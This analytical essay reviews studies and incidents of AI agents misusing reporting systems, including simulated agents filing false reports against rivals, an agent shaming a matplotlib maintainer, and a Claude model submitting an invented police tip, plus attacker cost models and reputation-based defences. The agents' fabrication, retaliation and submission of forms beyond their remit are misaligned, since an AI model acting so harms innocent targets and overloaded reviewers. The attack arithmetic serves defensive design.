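The explanation works less well for the chatbots. A chatbot earns a point by beating whichever opponent it meets, so removing an average competitor barely changes its chances of winning. It gains only by removing a competitor that is stronger than the rest. Perhaps the bad chatbots were trying to climb the leaderboard, which their instructions told them to think about each round. They may also have reported competitors without working out whether it would help.

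Random reporting would not explain their record. The model that judged the runs found that 56% of a sample of 887 chatbot agents had broken a rule, so random reports should have been right about half the time. This comparison is rough because the 56% covers whole runs, while each report was made at a single moment.

In the fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents and got most of the agents removed within three rounds. In the other two settings, the same prompt raised false reporting only modestly, and the prompted agents matched the fine-tuned ones only when the prompt hinted at misusing the system. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that fine-tuned agents adapt their reporting to the setting, while prompted agents report indiscriminately because of their instructions. But they fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-Next and prompted another, which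 is built to reason at length before it answers, and this may explain some of the difference.

### More competitors, no more abuse

False reports did not become more common as the number of agents grew. That is a little surprising, because each removal benefits the remaining agents less when there are more of them. If a removed agent's votes spread evenly, removing one of 16 marketing agents gives each remaining agent about 0.27 extra votes a round, while removing one of 64 gives each about 0.016. In a real market, a saboteur who had to pay for each attack would lose interest long before there were 64 competitors.

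Ye and Steinhardt suggest either that false reporting may be worthwhile whenever it is available, or that these models are not sophisticated enough to adjust to the competition. Both are possible, because reports were free in the simulation, so even a tiny gain made one worthwhile. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to charge agents for false reports and see whether they stop when the gain is smaller than the charge.

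### Were they really acting on their own?

The fine-tuned agents misused reports without being told or trained to, so in that sense they did it on their own. But Ye and Steinhardt had chosen training data known to make models behave badly, and even the mildest prompt told agents to disregard ethics. None of the bad agents in the experiment was an ordinary model simply told to sell more.

Ye and Steinhardt also repeated the marketing test with agents fine-tuned on only 1,000 samples, which should leave a model close to its original state. Neither the compliant agents nor the bad ones filed any reports. As the number of samples rose from 10,000 to 20,000, the bad agents filed a growing number of false reports, and the compliant agents filed a growing number of accurate ones. Ye and Steinhardt think that 1,000 samples were too few to produce coherent use of the reporting tool. It is also possible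 that the original model would seldom have reported anyone, in which case the harmful training created the abuse instead of uncovering an existing habit.

Businesses are unlikely to train their sales agents on bad medical advice. A developer is more likely to make a model misaligned by accident, and Ye and Steinhardt cite research in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks, with no harmful examples involved. An owner could also easily write "win at all costs" into a prompt. The experiment suggests that this might lead to some false reports the owner didn't ask for, though the prompt in the study went much further than most owners would.

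### What the simulation cannot show

The simulated platform was unusually easy to abuse. YouTube and Meta have people or software check reports, and neither permanently removes an account after a single unverified report. The closest real equivalent is probably a copyright notice, which can take down a page before anyone checks the claim. An agent on a real platform would also need an account, and its owner could face a ban or a lawsuit.

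The agents also faced a simpler choice than a real business does. Each round, they chose from three or four kinds of action, one of which was reporting a competitor. An agent that runs a shop could also change its prices, rewrite its listings or buy advertising, and it might never think of reporting a competitor.

Some of the "false" reports were probably true. A fairly cheap model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents had broken the rules, and a stronger model found that it had missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators. Ye and Steinhardt rightly call their figures for rule-breaking conservative for this reason. But the same error inflates the number of false reports, because a report against a missed violator counts as false. The stronger model found violations by 13% of the agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared in the marketing setting, 28% in the chatbot setting and 37% in the fishery.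 The error also affected the compliant agents' reports, so it is unlikely to explain why the rule-breaking agents' reports were so much less accurate.

The count of wrongful removals has a related weakness. An agent counted as compliant if it broke no rule during the run, but an agent removed by a false report after two rounds had thirteen fewer rounds in which to break one. Some compliant agents removed early would probably have cheated later. Removing them was still wrongful because they had not yet cheated, but the system may have been slightly better at telling compliant agents from cheaters than its scores indicate.

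The simulation has another gap that would make real attacks worse. Each agent had one identity, whereas a real attacker can open many accounts.

### One agent behind many sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated that kind of attacker in a used-car market where language models play twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator runs three, six or nine of the seller accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. All its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better ones, in several writing styles so that the accounts look unrelated. A buyer who pays $42,500, the lowest price for a "mint" car, gets one worth $5,000.

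Buyers rate the sellers. When fewer than 30% of an account's recent votes are positive, the operator drops it and opens another, which starts at 80% positive.

The buyers resisted the operator better than one might expect. With three accounts, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine of the twelve, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which company's model was buying. But attempted purchases fell from about ten a round to six as buyers turned down more listings. Honest sellers may have lost some of that trade, although there were also fewer of them left to buy from.

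Karten and colleagues wrote the fraud into the operator's role, so their results do not show whether a model would choose to cheat. They do show that one model can run many seller accounts at once, each with its own style. Someone who controlled nine accounts could use them to report a competitor as easily as to sell bad cars, although *Agent Bazaar* did not test that attack.

A second market in the same study suggests that findings from one model may not apply to others. Five firms sold an identical product and set their own prices, with no instruction to undercut anyone. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they cut prices below cost and 87% went bankrupt. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did. Models may differ as much in how readily they report a competitor, and Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents came from only two model families.

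### Competing for attention

Deception is better documented than false reporting among agents that compete for an audience. Ye and Steinhardt cite El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) among the studies in which social media agents that optimise for engagement learn to post misleading content, and they use its product descriptions and simulated users in their own marketing setting. The same pressure to win votes could lead agents to file false reports, which take votes away from competitors.

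There is also some evidence from Moltbook, a live social network where people deploy AI agents that post and vote among themselves. According to Ye and Steinhardt, a 2026 risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam found agents there posting manipulative content to win other agents' votes. This is closer to a fake review than to a false report, because the agents were trying to raise their own posts. People give these agents their aims, so owners may have wanted some of the manipulation.

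### A rejected contribution

In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming the maintainer, according to *Week 7, 2026* (2026), a weekly digest of technology news. The digest also lists an agent that published a negative article about an individual without human review, which may well be the same incident. The digest's account is short and second-hand, so its details may be wrong.

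If the account is accurate, the agent picked a target and tried to damage that person's reputation without a commercial reason, using a blog instead of a complaint form. Determining how far the agent acted on its own would require seeing its instructions, since an owner who told it to fight back against rejection would share the blame.

According to the digest, there is no standard way to trace an agent's actions to the person responsible. A business could therefore let an agent file false reports against its competitors, hope that nobody traces them back to it, and say that the agent acted alone if somebody does.

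### A false tip to the police

The Philadelphia case is much better documented, and the agent seems to have had no target. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test with instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form, which Claude filled in and sent.

Claude invented the tip, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description" although the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the test's instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports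 that a Claude model also sent forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives this behaviour its own category, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation.

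Claude had nothing to gain from the tip and no competitor to hurt. It was completing a task, and the form was on the page. In the same test on a marketplace, it could have pressed a "report this seller" button, which would have harmed the seller as much as a report from a competitor. Platforms cannot rely on motive to sort such reports, because an agent with no motive can write the same complaint as one trying to remove a rival.

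A seller would care even more about the delay than about the missing motive. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. A shop that lost its listing to a report like this in early October could have missed the whole Christmas season before the agent's owner noticed the mistake.

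## How does automation change the cost of an attack?

Automation cuts the cost of writing and filing a false report or fake review to a few cents. It lowers the cost of a credible account much less, and it doesn't change the price of a product that an attacker has to buy before reviewing it. Platforms also have to check the complaints they receive, so a large number of cheap complaints can hurt a rival through delay alone.

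### When an attack breaks even

Suppose an attacker needs *m* items, either fake reviews or false reports, to get past moderation. If each item survives with probability *s*, the attacker should expect to make *m*/*s* attempts, and each attempt costs *c*. The attack pays when the gain *G* is larger than the cost of all those attempts plus the expected penalty *E*, which is the chance of getting caught times the loss that would follow:

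*G* > *m* × *c* / *s* + *E*.

In a hypothetical campaign, the attacker needs 20 surviving reviews, half of all attempts survive, and success is worth $150. The campaign therefore takes about 40 attempts. When a person does the work by hand, each attempt costs $5, made up of $4.50 for 18 minutes of work at $15 an hour and 50 cents for the use of a $10 account that posts 20 reviews. The campaign costs $200, which is $50 more than success is worth. If an AI agent does the same work for 5 cents per attempt with the same accounts, the cost per attempt falls to $0.55 and the campaign costs $22. The attacker keeps $128 before any penalty.

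When attempts are cheaper, the platform has to catch far more of them to make the attack unprofitable. At $5 an attempt, removing just over a third of the fake reviews is enough. At $0.55, the platform has to remove about 93%, and a filter that strict will usually remove more honest reviews too. Penalties also have to be heavier. If the attacker has a 1% chance of getting caught, the loss has to exceed $12,800 to cancel the $128 profit on average. Google, however, asked for no money when it sued the men behind a flood of false copyright notices it had received.

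The formula treats each item's survival as a separate event, but a platform that spots a link between accounts may delete all 20 reviews together. If that happens half the time, the attacker wins $150 in half of all campaigns, or $75 on average, and spends 20 × *c* each time. The break-even point is the same as before, but each campaign is riskier. An attacker with one rival could lose everything it spent on a single campaign, while a broker running hundreds would see wins and losses mostly average out.

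Automation probably matters most for small targets. In the example, the smallest gain that makes an attack worthwhile falls from $200 to $22, which could make a café or a one-product shop worth attacking. Automation matters less when one legal notice can remove a page. With *m* = 1 and the same survival rate, a notice that costs $5 to prepare already costs only $10 per success, so the expense didn't stop most people from sending one.

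### Text was already nearly free

At GPT-4o mini's July 2024 price, writing an average Trustpilot review cost about $0.00003. A model a hundred times as expensive would write one for about a quarter of a cent.

Newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises the cost. A complaint that took 2,000 tokens to plan and write would cost 3 cents at GPT-4o's May 2024 price of $15 per million tokens. One columnist in Computer Weekly, a British technology magazine, estimates that appealing a council tax band with an AI agent takes "one click and about 12p", and expects the price to fall. That estimate is a better guide to what a tailored complaint costs, because an appeal also takes research and paperwork.

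### What an account costs

Most platforms ask a new user to confirm a phone number by text message, and a market exists to supply the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study published in the journal *Science* in December 2025, tracked a year of its prices, up to July 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages:

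| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in an interview quoted by The Jerusalem Post. But when the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers had to pay 10 cents for every attempt, including failures, each successful verification would cost about 48 cents from the first provider and 11 cents from the second.

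These are new accounts, which platforms distrust, so buying them lowers *s* as well as *c*. If only 5% of reviews from new accounts survive, 20 surviving reviews would cost $68, at 12 cents for the account and 5 cents for the agent's work on each attempt. The $10 accounts in the earlier example, with a survival rate of 50%, produce the same number for $22, though each account costs more than eighty times as much. The Singapore operator's packages, at S$139 to S$219, were priced high enough to pay people to post.

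That advantage depends on reusing accounts. If the platform closes each $10 account after two posts instead of 20, the automated campaign costs $202, slightly more than the original manual campaign.

Automation saves little on very cheap or very expensive attacks. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2022 study found that about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or roughly 5 cents each, which left almost nothing to save. An attacker who wants verified reviews on a rival's $25 Amazon product has to buy the product for each one. If half the reviews are removed, keeping 20 up takes 40 purchases, which cost about $1,070 including tax. Automation saves the most between these extremes, on sites that accept reviews or reports without a purchase but closely check the accounts behind them.

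### The work an agent takes over

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists the burdens people face when they deal with a government office, and the AI abilities that could remove them. People have to learn the rules and find out whether they have a claim. Then they fill in forms, gather documents and meet deadlines. They also have to put up with rejection and explain their case again to each new official.

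An agent's persistence may help someone who files false complaints against a competitor as much as its writing does. If the platform rejects a complaint or the target wins an appeal, the agent can respond or file another complaint. A person might give up after two rejections out of boredom or embarrassment. A third attempt by an agent costs a few more cents, while the target may have to spend another hour defending itself.

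There is little evidence so far that agents do all this at scale. Schmitz and colleagues searched twelve countries for public services where demand had surged and officials or credible outsiders blamed AI. They found 84 cases among 2,288 candidate services. In 87% of the cases the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text, and people generally still navigated the websites themselves. The researchers saw no sign of agents doing so on their own.

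But the method would probably miss such agents. Officials recognise AI by the style of long letters, and a form with short fields shows hardly any style. Agents can already fill in and submit forms by themselves, as one did with the Philadelphia police tip. Some people also already use AI in bad faith. The 84 cases include fake medical certificates in Brazil and organised campaigns to challenge voters' registrations in the United States.

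### Is identity still the bottleneck?

In the invented example, the account is 10% of the cost of an attempt by hand and 91% of the cost of an automated one. Making the agent's work free would save the attacker only another 5 cents. On this view, platforms should concentrate on identity because it is the one part of an attack that AI does not make cheap. The Cambridge prices give this some support, because they vary widely with local conditions. A verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $0.08 in Russia, and the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Schmitz and colleagues also recommend digital identity, because it lets an office enforce a limit on requests per person.

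Agents weaken this bottleneck by making an account's history cheaper to build. They can also write in many styles, so the platform may take longer to link an account's reviews, which would let the attacker post more from that account. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, no longer do so reliably, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Bans also achieve little when accounts are cheap. LWN, a news site about free software, describes a project that banned people who sent it AI-written reports, but this does not work if they can open a new account the next day.

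Some attacks need very few accounts. Even if it had cost $1,000 to get the Sidesk account into Amazon's brand registry, that would come to only 26 cents for each of its 3,850 alleged takedown requests. For legal notices, the price of an account matters less than how much one identity can do before anyone checks it.

A phone number is no longer much of an obstacle in most countries. Identity is still expensive where the platform ties it to a confirmed purchase, a legal document or a long record that it examines, and a refundable deposit on each report could also raise *c*. But these measures also burden honest complainants, many of whom have less to gain from a report than a saboteur does.

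### What a flood costs the defender

The platform's costs have not fallen as fast as the attacker's. If a verifier earns $15 an hour and needs ten minutes for a report, each check costs $2.50, whether the report is true or false. The attacker spends $0.55 a report, less than a quarter of that. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026) claims a far larger gap for financial firms. Five working days are 480 times as long as five minutes, but both figures come from the headline of an opinion piece by a financial company's chief executive, so they only illustrate the problem.

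The delay caused by an attack can do more damage than its direct cost. Suppose a platform's staff can check 100 reports a day and normally receive 90. An attacker adds 60 a day for ten days, or 600 in total, at a cost of $330. The staff fall 50 reports further behind each day, so after ten days 500 are waiting and a new report takes five days to reach the front. Once the attack stops, the staff can clear only ten extra reports a day, so they need another 50 days to catch up.

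A much smaller flood can slow a team that is already close to its limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and checks vary in length, the average time from arrival to verdict is

1 / (reports the team can check per day − reports that arrive per day).

If reviewers can handle 100 reports a day and receive 90, the average report takes a tenth of a day to clear. Nine extra reports a day, which cost about $5 in total, bring arrivals to 99 and raise the average to a full day.

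Whether a full review queue hurts a rival depends on whether its listing stays up during the wait. If the platform removes a listing first and hears the appeal later, a full queue keeps an innocent seller's listing down for longer. If the platform leaves listings up until a verifier decides, a full queue protects sellers who are breaking the rules, because honest reports about them wait too.

Platforms can defend against part of this by grouping reports. If all 600 reports concern one listing, the verifier can treat them as a single case and the queue barely grows. To fill the queue, the attacker has to accuse many sellers, most of whom are not competitors worth harming. An agent can make grouping harder by tailoring its complaints, accusing the same seller of a different offence on each of its listings. Grouping by seller would still help, but the verifier would have to read every accusation.

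### The flood at cURL

The best record of how automated reports affect the people who check them comes from cURL, a free data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones and cars. Outsiders send the project reports of security flaws, and a small team checks each one. In *The pressure*, lead developer Stenberg says that by spring 2026 the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. None of the senders was trying to sabotage a business, so the case is evidence only about the work of checking reports.

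From April 2019 the project paid rewards for genuine flaws, totalling over $100,000 for 87 of them. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in plausible reports that AI had made up, some of which took a long time to disprove. Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for inventing flaws. He rejected charging a fee per report because international payments create extra work and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

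He suspects the money attracted much of the junk. But Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid for reports, saw little or no increase over the same year, so rewards cannot be the whole explanation.

Then the reports became more accurate. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that from March 2026 the team received about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI, and that the share describing real vulnerabilities returned to 15–16%. Dropping the rewards may have helped, but AI tools were improving quickly at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. The team now had to read about six or seven reports to find a real flaw, compared with more than 20 in 2025. Its total workload still rose, because it also had to fix each real flaw, trace its origin and explain it to the public.

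In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting security reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the break as a relief, with no emergencies and a single report that reached Stenberg by e-mail. The project could hardly refuse reports all the time. That autumn one report revealed a serious flaw, and the team released its next version a few weeks early to fix it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The other 21 flaws in that release were less serious, but the team could not have identified the urgent report without reading the rest.

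By late October the curl team was so overloaded that it moved all minor reports to a public list, hoping volunteers would share the work. A few days later Anthropic, whose free scanning service the project had joined, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one e-mail. The team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were not bugs at all, including one whose proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn that made-up reports have practically disappeared, and that the harder problem is now "high volume, high quality".

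A business could exploit that against a competitor without lying. Most large shops have some listings that break a minor rule, such as a missing size chart or an exaggerated adjective. If 15% of a rival's 500 listings break such a rule, an agent could file 75 accurate reports for about $41. The platform would have no reason to punish the complainant, and its staff would have to check all 75. Stenberg's team has begun to treat the most trivial findings as ordinary bugs, and a platform could likewise decline to act on faults that harm no customer.

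### Complaint offices in 2025 and 2026

Public bodies that handle complaints have met the same problem, with more people involved and more at stake. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, explains that the effort of writing used to keep many people with a grievance from complaining. Language models remove much of that effort for everyone, whether or not the grievance is real.

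The rise in the length of British complaints is clearer than the rise in their number. An association of local government lawyers says that most are now ten times as long as they used to be and that the longest known has about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. Some cite foreign court cases that do not apply in Britain. Information requests to London's transport authority, by contrast, were only 5% above their previous peak. If each report in the earlier example took twice as long to check, the staff could handle 50 a day instead of 100 and would fall 40 behind every day, even if the number of reports stayed the same. A cap on reports per person would not prevent this backlog, but a word limit would help, and some British bodies have introduced one.

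It is rarely possible to say how much of a surge in complaints AI caused. Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with estate and letting agents, rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI tools among the causes, alongside housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

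The largest recorded surge in complaints was at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks and other financial companies. It received 1.6 million in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the bureau partly blames language models and AI agents for letting bad actors send "duplicative and spurious" complaints. The bureau also blames credit repair companies, which charge people to dispute entries on their credit records and did so long before AI agents existed. Credit and consumer reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 complaints, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

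The bureau kept up because it mostly passes complaints on, so the accused companies did much of the checking. Of the complaints it sent to companies, it forwarded 97% within a day, and the companies answered more than 99% on time. It found only 7% of complaints not actionable, but that figure is little help in judging how many of the rest were honest. A marketplace that forwards accusations to sellers and demands a quick reply would save its own staff work in the same way, leaving sellers to deal with the flood of accusations.

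Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain on governments to be moderate so far, and expect fees, limits and similar obstacles to stop most floods. Such obstacles are quick to put in place, but they tend to deter poorer and less confident people first, and may not stop someone who floods an office on purpose. The trade group for the three big American credit bureaus has asked the CFPB for similar obstacles, including a two-step login and a cap on complaints per phone number, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Most of the complaints are about the bureaus, so they gain from any fall in complaints, including honest ones. At the American average of 26 cents for a verified number, a cap of five complaints per number would add about 5 cents to the cost of each false complaint.

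## Which ways of weighing reports resist abuse?

A platform that cannot check every report carefully can decide how much weight to give each one and how to treat complainants who file false ones. Ye and Steinhardt compared five designs for this in the simulated markets where their AI agents had misused reports. The most dependable design gives every complainant a reputation that falls by a larger amount with each new false report. In their setup, however, a new account can trigger a check on its own, so an attacker who can easily get new accounts can avoid the penalty.

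### Five designs

Naive, the design that their agents had misused, removes the target of every report without checking it. It costs nothing to run.

In Checked, a language model verifies each report. It reads the platform's rules, the accused agent's public actions over the last three rounds and the complainant's reason, then answers 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1 leads to removal. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, because a large one would cost too much on a big platform. Every report still requires a check, and a complainant whose report fails loses nothing and can file another in the next round.

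Backfire uses the same check but removes the complainant if the report fails it. That discourages floods of false reports, but it also removes honest complainants who make a mistake or whose true report the verifier rejects. Suppose an honest user is right 95% of the time, and the verifier rejects every mistaken report and 10% of the true ones. Each report then has a 14.5% chance of getting the user removed, and the chance over five reports is 54%, so sensible users would stop reporting.

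RepVote gives each complainant a reporter reputation:

*r* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of the complainant's past reports that the verifier upheld and *f* the number it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set *α* to 2 and *β* to 1, which amounts to crediting every newcomer with two upheld reports and one rejected one, so a new account starts at 2/3. When an agent reports a competitor, the platform adds the agent's reputation to a running total against that competitor. It calls in the verifier only when the total reaches 2/3, then updates the reputation of everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero. Two complainants with reputations of 0.3 need a third before the platform looks at their claim. RepVote never removes anyone for a false report, but it spends fewer and fewer checks on a habitual liar. Its weakness is reputation laundering, in which a complainant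 mixes true reports with false ones to keep a good score.

EscRepVote makes each new false report count for more than the one before:

*r* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2).

Ye and Steinhardt set *k* to 3, so the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. A newcomer again starts at 2/3. One false report halves that to 1/3, while under RepVote it would fall only to 1/2. The formula's effect depends mostly on a long record, though, which an account that files a single report doesn't have.

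### How far laundering gets an attacker

Suppose a complainant has filed 10 true reports and 10 false ones. RepVote gives them a reputation of (2 + 10) / (3 + 10 + 10), or 0.52. A flat triple penalty for each false report would give 12/43, or 0.28. Under EscRepVote, the penalty escalates, so the ten false reports count as 3 × 55 = 165 and the reputation drops to 12/178, or 0.07. Triggering a check would take two such complainants under RepVote, three under the flat triple penalty and ten under EscRepVote.

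The difference widens with more reports of the same mixture. After 20 true and 20 false reports, the RepVote reputation is still 0.51, because in the long run it settles at the share of reports that are true. With the flat triple penalty, it settles at 0.25 for this mixture. Under EscRepVote, the reputation does not level off in this way, and it has already fallen to 0.03 after the same 40 reports.

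Ye and Steinhardt also calculate how many false reports a launderer can file without dropping below the starting reputation. RepVote requires two true reports for every false one, and the flat triple penalty requires six. EscRepVote requires 3*f*(*f* + 1) true reports for *f* false ones, which is 6 for one false report and 330 for ten. Out of 300 reports, a launderer could file 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the flat triple penalty and 9 under EscRepVote. The attacker does best by filing all the true reports first. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the general pattern of building a reputation and then exploiting it as "oscillation".

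As Ye and Steinhardt describe the rule, the total against a target grows until a check takes place, so a single account with a reputation of 0.07 could apparently trigger a check by reporting the same rival in ten different rounds. A platform could easily prevent this by counting each account only once per target.

A harder problem is that EscRepVote also lowers the reputation of honest complainants who report a lot. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the reputation of anyone who files a steady fraction of false reports falls towards zero, however small the fraction. They present this as a defence against laundering, but the proof applies equally to a trademark owner who is wrong 1% of the time. That owner's reputation would drop below its starting value after about 3,200 reports and reach 0.40 after 10,000, even though the owner meets the 99% accuracy that Amazon requires of brands in Project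 Zero. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this decline to appear.

A platform could fix it by counting only a complainant's latest 100 reports. The trademark owner, with one error in the window, would then stay at about 0.96. A launderer could again file some false reports, five in every hundred indefinitely, but that is still far fewer than the 33 that RepVote allows.

### How the designs scored

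Ye and Steinhardt tested each design in the same three settings against the same four kinds of bad agent. As before, a score of 1 means the design did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Setting | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
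| Marketing | Hinted to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told outright to misuse them | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Hinted to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told outright to misuse them | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
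| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Hinted to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told outright to misuse them | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports worked better than not checking them in all 12 conditions, even with a tiny model as the verifier. In the last row, the gain is too small to show at two decimal places, and both designs did worse than chance.

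EscRepVote came first or second in 11 conditions and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first more often, in five conditions, but it also had the worst result in the table, 0.72 with fine-tuned chatbots, which is worse than random removals would have done.

Backfire works well when bad agents file many false reports, because each one can get the agent that filed it removed. But it also steadily removes compliant agents because of their own mistakes and the verifier's. In the marketing test with agents told to win at all costs, it removed about the same share of rule-breakers as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of compliant agents. A platform rarely knows in advance what kind of attacker it faces, which is a good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

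Small differences in the table, such as a lead of 2.43 over 2.22, could easily be chance. Ye and Steinhardt averaged eight runs for each score. When they reran EscRepVote with four runs per condition to test different values of *k*, the same settings produced 3.40 instead of 2.76 for the fine-tuned marketing agents, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 for the chatbots told to win at all costs. There is better evidence that EscRepVote improves on RepVote, because it beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 conditions. The choice of *k* = 3 is less certain. It scored best in six of nine comparisons, but the scores for other values varied without a pattern.

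EscRepVote also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in 8 of the 12 conditions, with results ranging from 37% less to 71% more. The 71% increase came in the marketing test with agents explicitly told to misuse reports, which is when a platform would most want to save checks.

### The new-account gap

A simulated agent that lost its good reputation could not escape the consequences, but on most real platforms it could open another account. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* uses the term "whitewashing" for abandoning an identity with a bad record and starting again with a new one.

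EscRepVote is highly vulnerable to attackers who use each account only once. Ye and Steinhardt set the threshold for a check at 2/3, equal to the starting reputation, so that one report from a newcomer would trigger a check and the system would respond quickly in the early rounds. A false report from a new account therefore triggers a check too. The account's reputation then falls to 1/3, but this doesn't matter to an attacker who won't use the account again.

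Each report a platform checks gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If the verifier wrongly upholds a false report 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, 50 false reports from 50 new accounts have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of causing a wrongful removal. At the prices the Cambridge researchers found, phone verifications for 50 Amazon accounts would cost about $6. Errors about one listing are not fully independent, which lowers the real probability, but an agent could raise it by making each complaint different.

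Attackers have no reason to launder when false reports from new accounts are about ten times cheaper. If an agent's work costs 5 cents a report, as in the earlier example, a launderer spends $15 on 300 reports to get nine false ones past EscRepVote, or about $1.67 each. A false report from a new account costs 17 cents, and the escalating penalty does not prevent it.

### Closing the gap

The most direct fix is to check each claim once. The platform would treat all reports that accuse the same listing of breaking the same rule as one claim, and keep the verdict until the listing changes or someone supplies new evidence. Fifty accounts that make the same accusation would then trigger one check, with a 2% risk of a mistake. An attacker could spread the accounts over ten different rules, which raises the risk to 18%, or over five listings and ten rules, which brings it back to 64%. But then a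 mistake would remove only one of the five listings.

Checking a claim only once also leaves violations the verifier missed in place for longer. If it misses 20% of real violations, those listings stay up after an honest report, and later complainants can't get them checked again without new evidence. An AI agent can write, in seconds, something that looks like new evidence, so the platform would have to define what counts, such as a photograph of the item or an order number.

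A second check before any removal would add little work, because the platform needs it only when the first check finds a violation. If the two checks err independently, the risk of a wrongful removal across 50 separate claims falls from 64% to 2%. But two runs of the same model will often make the same mistake. If the second check repeats the first one's error half the time, the risk is still about 39%, so the second verifier should be a different model or, better, a person. The platform would also act on fewer true reports. If each verifier recognises 90% of violations, two independent ones would both recognise only 81%.

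The platform could also lower the starting reputation. Setting *β* to 18 instead of 1 starts everyone at 0.1, so it takes seven new accounts to trigger a check. Fifty accounts would then trigger only seven checks, with a 13% risk. The attacker can respond by buying seven times as many accounts, at a cost of about $42 in phone verifications. But under the RepVote formula, an honest newcomer would need 34 upheld reports before one of their reports could trigger a check alone, and someone whose charger overheated may never file a second report.

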